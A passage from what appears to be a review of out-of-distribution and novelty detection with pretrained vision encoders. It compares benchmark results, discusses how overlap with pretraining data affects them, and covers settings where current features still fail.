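Fine-tuning made results worse when the ID data was all of ImageNet. The table below covers the four older test sets and includes a result from *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which applies the neighbor distance to DINOv2.

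| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| KNN+ (SupCon ResNet-50) | 38.5% | 90.9% |
| KNN+ with clipped activations | 26.5% | 93.8% |
| DINOv2, neighbor distance | 28.3% | 92.2% |
| DINOv2, distance to nearest class mean | 31.6% | 92.5% |
| DINOv2 fine-tuned, best detector for each metric | 41.6% | 90.4% |

Without any contrastive training on ImageNet, DINOv2 with a plain distance beats KNN+, but it does not beat KNN+ with clipping. The DINOv2 network that Cappio Borlino and colleagues used has about 300 million parameters, more than ten times as many as a ResNet-50, so network size may explain part of the gain.

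More recent results show the same split between far and near novelty. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, a score that appears to be the neighbor distance on pretrained features reaches an AUROC of 99.6% on images from other domains but only 65.1% on novel classes from the same domain. On a DINOv2 network trained with cross-entropy on the ID data, the neighbor distance reaches 91.0% on other domains and 75.8% on novel classes. Adding a filter that rejects images from other domains gives 99.0% and 73.9%, each close to the better of the two earlier results.

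Larger encoders narrow the gap on small benchmarks. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies Mahalanobis distance to DINOv3 features without labels. On the hardest of its three tests with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, AUROC rises from 86.4% with the small encoder to 92.3% with the base encoder and 97.0% with the large one. These results don't favor neighbor distances, because the score comes from a Gaussian fitted to the features.

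The hardest cases at ImageNet scale remain unsolved. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) builds a test set from images in ImageNet's validation set. With EVA02-L, a large pretrained transformer, the best of 21 detectors has an FPR95 of 16.9% on NINCO but about 64% on the new set. Both figures are optimistic because the best detector is chosen separately for each test set.

### When the encoder has already seen the novel classes

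The main objection to these results is that the "novel" classes may not be novel to the encoder. ImageNet contains cats, dogs, ships and trucks, so a network trained on its labels has already learned to separate most of CIFAR-10's classes. CSI, by contrast, has to detect a cat after seeing only dogs. Comparing the AUROCs of CSI and DN2 therefore doesn't show which method is better at recognizing something it has never encountered.

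To limit overlap between the pretraining data and the novel classes, Cohen and colleagues did not use ImageNet as a source of novel images when their encoder had been trained on it. For ImageNet-30, they chose CLIP to avoid an encoder trained on exactly those class labels. But CLIP's 400 million captioned images almost certainly include flowers, pets and food. After web-scale pretraining, hardly any everyday class can safely be considered unseen.

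The problem predates these encoders. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) points out that earlier work on discovering new classes already relied on ImageNet networks that had been trained on some of the "unseen" classes. Removing those classes from pretraining made only a marginal difference in its experiment. But its task was to group images of new classes as well as recognize known ones, which may depend on pretraining differently than novelty detection does.

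*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) provides stronger evidence that overlap with the pretraining data matters. Pretrained transformers detected new classes well when the data resembled their pretraining images, including some medical ones. When both the known and the novel images were very different from the pretraining data, the encoder mapped them all to the same small region, and detection was poor, even though the best score for the transformers was chosen using the test data. A detector's result on CIFAR-10 may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would work on, for example, an unusual kind of scan.

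Overlap can also make detection harder. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) took networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained only a new final layer on CIFAR-10, and scored images by maximum softmax probability. They compared novel images from CIFAR-100 with held-out images from 30 ImageNet classes, after removing classes that overlapped with the ID data.

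| Pretraining of the ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 88.3% | 95.8% |
| BYOL, no labels | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| SwAV, no labels | 85.0% | 81.1% |
| MoCo v2, no labels | 84.8% | 69.4% |

Familiarity helped the network pretrained with labels and hurt two of the three others. Miyai and colleagues argue that pretraining with labels gathers each ImageNet class into its own region, away from the CIFAR-10 classes. Without labels, images of one ImageNet class scatter more widely, and some land where the new classifier is confident. They propose scoring by neighbor distance on the pretrained features instead, which requires no classifier. So the overlap can inflate or lower the score, depending on the kind of pretraining.

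*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a related mistake that lowers results. If researchers fine-tune a network on a class and later relabel that class as novel, detection can fall below chance. For one class, AUROC was 32.6% with the class in the training data and 91.1% after retraining without it.

A more basic reply is that a deployed detector only needs to detect what is novel to its task. A food classifier should flag a selfie even if its encoder was pretrained on faces. Zhang and colleagues define OOD data relative to a reference distribution, so a photograph of a car is OOD for a dataset of animals. Miyai and colleagues likewise count any class outside the classifier's task as novel. Under these definitions, an encoder pretrained on cars is better suited to detecting them as novel.

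This reply justifies using pretrained encoders, and it makes the benchmark results relevant to applications where the novelties are mostly ordinary things in the wrong place. It is not a reason to extend those results to a new disease or an unfamiliar manufacturing fault, which the encoder probably has not seen. A test set for such cases has to contain novelties that were absent from pretraining as well.

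### Where good features are still missing

Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* that the features now matter more than the scoring method. On one-class CIFAR-10, scoring by neighbor distance reached 97.1% with DINO features, and 98.4% after further training on the ID images with DINO's objective. They consider this dataset practically solved, but describe several settings in which the same method fails.

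Features that are better for classification are not always better for novelty detection. Masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images, do well on many supervised tasks after fine-tuning, but they reached only 78.1% on CIFAR-10 when scored by neighbor distance. The nearest neighbors in their feature space tended to share colors with the test image rather than show the same kind of object.

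DINO features also perform poorly on cluttered scenes and closely related classes. Reiss and colleagues took photographs of vehicles from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and treated bicycles as the novel class. AUROC was 61.5% on whole photographs and 73.4% on cropped objects. With many bird species as normal data and others as novel, AUROC was 74.5%. Fine-tuning with the mean-shifted loss raised the bird result to 80.1% but barely changed the whole-photograph result, which was 61.7%.

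Detectors for industrial images also need better features. *LIBAD* (2026), a benchmark for faults in battery electrodes, compares three generations of DINO in four existing detectors. M3DM, which stores features of normal samples in a memory bank, had an FPR95 of 77.8% with the first DINO and 61.6% with DINOv3. The best of the four detectors still had an FPR95 of 59.5%.

For some kinds of data, learned features offer no advantage yet. Reiss and colleagues report that handcrafted descriptions of surface shape beat learned features on 3D scans. On tabular data, nearest-neighbor scoring had an AUROC of 90.2% with the raw data and 89.4% with the better of two learned representations.

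The last difficulty would remain even with a perfect encoder. Suppose one company wants to detect new car models and another wants to detect unusual driving. Both could have the same training videos, and each would consider the other's anomalies false alarms. The normal data doesn't determine which differences count, so the designer has to specify them, for example by labeling the attributes the detector should ignore.
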